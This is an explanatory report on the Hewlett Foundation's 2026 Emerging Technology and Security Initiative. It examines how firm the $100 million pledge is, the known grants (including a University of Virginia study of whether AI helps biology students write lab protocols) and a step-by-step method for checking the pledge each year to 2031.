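In 2026 Hewlett set its own public target of $100 million by 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Outsiders can check this target more easily than the 2023 pledge, because Hewlett is solely responsible for it and publishes its grants. But Hewlett worded the target loosely. Recipients have so far announced four related grants totaling $9.65 million, and some of that may not count toward the target.

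### The February and July announcements

Hewlett first announced $10 million in exploratory grants in February 2026, to test the field before settling on a strategy. On 16 July, at the Aspen Security Forum, it announced the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) wrote that the initiative "aims to provide $100 million through 2031", and that it planned another $10 million in exploratory grants during the rest of 2026. The money is for universities, think tanks and other independent institutions in the United States and abroad.

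The initiative has three priorities:

- **Critical infrastructure.** Hewlett wants to protect power grids, water systems and hospitals against attackers who use AI. It also counts the "information ecosystem" as infrastructure, so work against online propaganda qualifies.
- **Weaknesses in new technologies.** The initiative will start with biotechnology and quantum computing. Quantum computers may one day be able to break the encryption that now protects government and financial data.
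- **Global governance.** Hewlett wants to help US states, allied governments and others write rules for these technologies, while supporting American leadership in them.

Amber Miller, a physicist who became Hewlett's president in September 2024, argues that industry moves too fast and government too slowly for either to balance innovation and security alone. She wants independent institutions to fill the gap. In an April op-ed for RealClearPolicy, *AI Governance Gap Needs Oversight*, she warned that attackers could already use AI to take over hospitals or cripple air traffic control. She wrote that much of this infrastructure is hard to defend because it is spread across many places and its protection is badly underfunded. She did not cite a specific attack of this kind.

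Eli Sugarman, who is leading the initiative's start-up phase, is more concerned with the quality of the debate. He complains that people arguing about AI talk past each other and don't answer ordinary people's questions about their safety and their families. He wants to fund practical work and bring together people from government, industry and civil society. He has moved between sectors himself. According to his Hewlett Foundation biography, after running the Cyber Initiative he was a vice president at the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content.

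### How firm the promise is

"Aims to provide" states an intention, which is weaker than a commitment. If Hewlett gave only $70 million by the end of 2031, it would miss a target without breaking a binding promise. Hewlett's second release, on 21 July, called the programme "a five-year, $100 million grantmaking initiative". Rehman (2026), in *Hewlett Foundation Launches $100 Million Initiative Supporting Quantum and Emerging Technology Security*, reproduced the release for readers in the quantum industry. The second wording sounds firmer, but it describes the programme's size without adding a commitment, so the 16 July wording is the safer standard.

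Some evidence suggests that the plan is more than publicity. A job notice, *Head of Emerging Technology and Security Initiative* (2026), shows that Hewlett's board approved the strategy in July and that the foundation was looking for a permanent leader at a salary of up to $400,000. The notice does not mention how much money the board approved.

The $100 million is not all for AI, and Hewlett has not published a split among the three technologies. A split might be hard to make because some projects deal with AI and biology together.

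It is also unclear whether the exploratory grants count. Hewlett wrote that the initiative "builds on" the February grants, which suggests they are separate, but it planned to make the other $10 million in grants after announcing the initiative. If all $20 million counts, Hewlett has to give another $80 million. If none of it does, Hewlett would give $120 million in total.

Spread evenly over five years, the $100 million would come to $20 million a year, or about 3% of the $631 million Hewlett awarded in 2024. Quantum Computing Report's *Hewlett Foundation Launches $100M Initiative Targeting AI, Biotechnology and Quantum Security* gives $20 million as the annual allocation. Hewlett's July announcement has no yearly figure, so the reporter may have divided the total by five. The Cyber Initiative averaged about $16 million a year over its ten years. The new initiative would be a little larger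 each year, but it has to cover three technologies.

### The grants found so far

The two exploratory grants that Hewlett named in July went to the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, and to Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security.

The Hoover Institution is using its grant to launch the Tech Futures Lab, which tries to anticipate technological surprises that could put the United States at a disadvantage. Researchers, investors, company executives and officials will work through scenarios and war games, and the lab will publish assessments. Amy Zegart, who leads it with Herbert Lin, said discussions of technology risk are too often driven by "fear, herd thinking, and evidence-free conjecture". The grant also supports Tech Track II, an annual meeting of officials, technology executives and academics. The success of both will be hard to measure,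 because surprises that were prevented can't be counted.

Vanderbilt is building a more definite product, the Synthetic Information Filtering Testbed (SIFT), a closed environment for studying AI propaganda (Vanderbilt University, 2026). The researchers will use AI to write messages like those in a hostile influence campaign, try to detect such messages among real online conversations, and look for signs that accounts are working together. They plan to release the testbed to others by the end of the grant in October 2027. The institute can also spend some of the money on other national security problems as they come up.

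Miller's op-ed describes the early grants as work on technological surprise and on defence against a large foreign cyberattack. The description fits Hoover well but SIFT less well, because SIFT studies persuasion rather than hacking. SIFT does fit Hewlett's broad definition of infrastructure.

Hoover and Vanderbilt account for $5 million, half of the February round. It is unclear who received the rest. Grantable's *The William & Flora Hewlett Foundation* (2026), an AI-compiled profile, links the February announcement to $1.5 million for ten unnamed non-profits. That sum may instead be for Hewlett's arts commissions, the next item on the profile's list.

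Two more grants became public later in the year. The University of Virginia received one for a study of AI and biological risk. Virtual Routes, which runs cybersecurity fellowships and courses in Europe, received the other to set up a research centre, according to Virtual Routes' *The Emerging Technology and Security Observatory*. The centre's name is almost the same as the initiative's, which suggests but doesn't prove a connection.

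| Recipient | Amount | Term | Part of the 2026 programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover Institution | $2,500,000 | Unclear | Exploratory grant |
| Vanderbilt University | $2,500,000 | October 2025 to October 2027 | Exploratory grant |
| University of Virginia | $3,400,000 | Unclear | Unconfirmed |
| Virtual Routes | $1,250,000 | Three years | Unconfirmed |

Vanderbilt's grant term began four months before Hewlett announced the exploratory grants and more than nine months before it announced the initiative. A count that starts in July 2026 would leave this grant out.

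### The Virginia study

The Virginia grant is the largest of the four, and the first traceable Hewlett grant mainly about whether AI models are dangerous. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the university, and his colleagues received it on 12 September 2026. They want to know whether a model's benchmark scores (its results on standard sets of test questions) are a good guide to biological risk. According to Turner, companies and governments base decisions about that risk largely on these scores. But a model that answers hard questions about viruses may still be of little use to someone who has never grown a virus.

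UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes the design:

1. The team will recruit about 150 upper-level undergraduates and first-year graduate students in biology and related fields.
2. It will randomly assign each student to use either a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable available, or only a web search.
3. The students will write or correct laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment.
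4. Signature Science, the team's industry partner, will score each protocol and try to carry it out in a real laboratory, without knowing which group wrote it. All the experiments will use harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so if the AI group writes clearly better protocols, the model is the likely reason. Blind scoring prevents the scorers' opinions of AI from affecting the results. The laboratory work matters because a protocol can look convincing on paper and still fail.

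The study should therefore give a good estimate of how much AI helps students write working protocols. It will be harder to tell whether benchmark scores predict that help. Testing a single model would give the team only one overall score to compare with one measured benefit, which is too little to establish a pattern. The team would need several models with different scores, or several kinds of task on which one model's scores differ. The university's description doesn't make clear which approach the team will take.

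Earlier studies show why the laboratory stage is worth paying for. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models did much better on computer-based biology problems than novices with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. Nobody had to handle a sample to solve those problems. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting five practical tasks.

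Virginia's design falls between the two, since students write the protocols and professionals carry them out. This makes it easier to tell bad instructions from clumsy technique, but the study can't show whether the students could have done the experiments themselves. The students also study biology, so they already know more than the complete beginners who worry many biosecurity experts.

In a separate part of the project, focused on prevention, Tom Hartvigsen and Chirag Agarwal will test whether they can remove dangerous knowledge from a model without damaging its useful abilities.

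The university's announcement names Hewlett as the funder but not the programme that paid. The grant's subject fits the initiative's priority on weaknesses in biotechnology, and the grant came two months after the initiative's launch. The grant could equally be part of the second $10 million in exploratory grants. Hewlett would have to confirm which.

### How Hewlett's aims compare with the 2023 priorities

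The closest match is on international rules for AI, but the ten foundations paid for advocacy by civil society groups, while Hewlett focuses more on helping governments. In Lidji's podcast *Amber Miller, President of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*, Miller pointed to the influence of "middle powers" and of authorities below the national level, which may explain why the initiative includes US states.

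Both programmes also cover false information online. The ten foundations placed their work on disinformation under democracy and rights. Hewlett treats manipulation as a security threat, and Vanderbilt's researchers study it as something adversaries do to a country.

The overlap is smaller on the accountability of AI companies. Independent tests like Virginia's could make AI models easier for the public to understand, which the ten foundations also wanted. But the ten included work on racial and economic bias and on monopoly in the technology industry, and Hewlett mentions neither in its three priorities. Hewlett plans "constructive engagement with technology companies" on safety and says it will protect the independence of civil society. Some groups that campaign against those companies may doubt it can do both.

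None of the initiative's stated aims concerns wages or working conditions, although Miller's op-ed refers to working-class Americans who worry about their jobs, and Hewlett has paid for research on work through other programmes. The 2023 priorities do not mention power grids, pathogens or encryption. Humanity AI has stayed closer to the 2023 list. Its first grants went to work on democratic institutions, workers' rights, journalism and education, according to the Ford Foundation. Hewlett's initiative is therefore a poor substitute for the work that the ten foundations described.

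### Outside assessments

Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of the initiative or any criticism aimed directly at it, which is unsurprising because it is only a few months old.

Inside Philanthropy's *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* (2026) describes the initiative as "apparently proactive", meaning that Hewlett seeks out its grantees instead of inviting open applications. This approach could draw criticism because universities and think tanks with established expertise have the best chance, and newer groups could easily miss out. However, according to the job notice, the initiative's head is expected to look for promising experts who get too little attention.

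In the Cyber Initiative's first year, after Hewlett made large grants to three universities, *Hewlett's Is Upping Its Bet on Cybersecurity* (2014) left open whether the programme could achieve its goals and asked whether the money was going in the right direction. The same question applies to the new initiative, because three of the four grants in the table went to universities or a centre within one. Hewlett says it will favour practical, near-term solutions to security problems, so it is fair to ask what these grants produce.

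Even if the money arrives on time, its effect may be impossible to establish. In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation called that programme "indispensable" in building the field of cyber policy, but admitted that this was hard to prove. Interest in the subject might have grown without Hewlett's grants.

### Checking the promise each year to 2031

The initiative has an amount and an end date, but it lacks a clear starting point and a promise of public reports, so an outsider has to supply both:

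1. Keep a copy of the 16 July 2026 release and judge Hewlett by its wording.
2. Each January, search Hewlett's grants database for awards made since mid-2025. Look under Special Projects, where the initiative sits, and search for the names of known grantees as well as for "AI".
3. Count each grant once, at its full value, in the year Hewlett awarded it.
4. Keep one total that includes the exploratory grants and another that leaves them out. Ask Hewlett about any grant whose programme is unclear, beginning with Virginia and Virtual Routes.
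5. Note which grants involve AI, so that nobody mistakes the whole $100 million for AI funding.
6. Compare the totals with an even pace, which would reach about $50 million by the end of 2028. A slower start is a reason to ask questions, but Hewlett has not promised a yearly amount.
7. Look for results as well as payments. Vanderbilt's testbed is due by October 2027, and the head of the initiative has to assess its impact, so ask Hewlett to publish those assessments.
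8. Check the totals against Hewlett's tax returns as they come out. The return for 2031 won't be available until some time in 2032 at the earliest, so any verdict before then is provisional.
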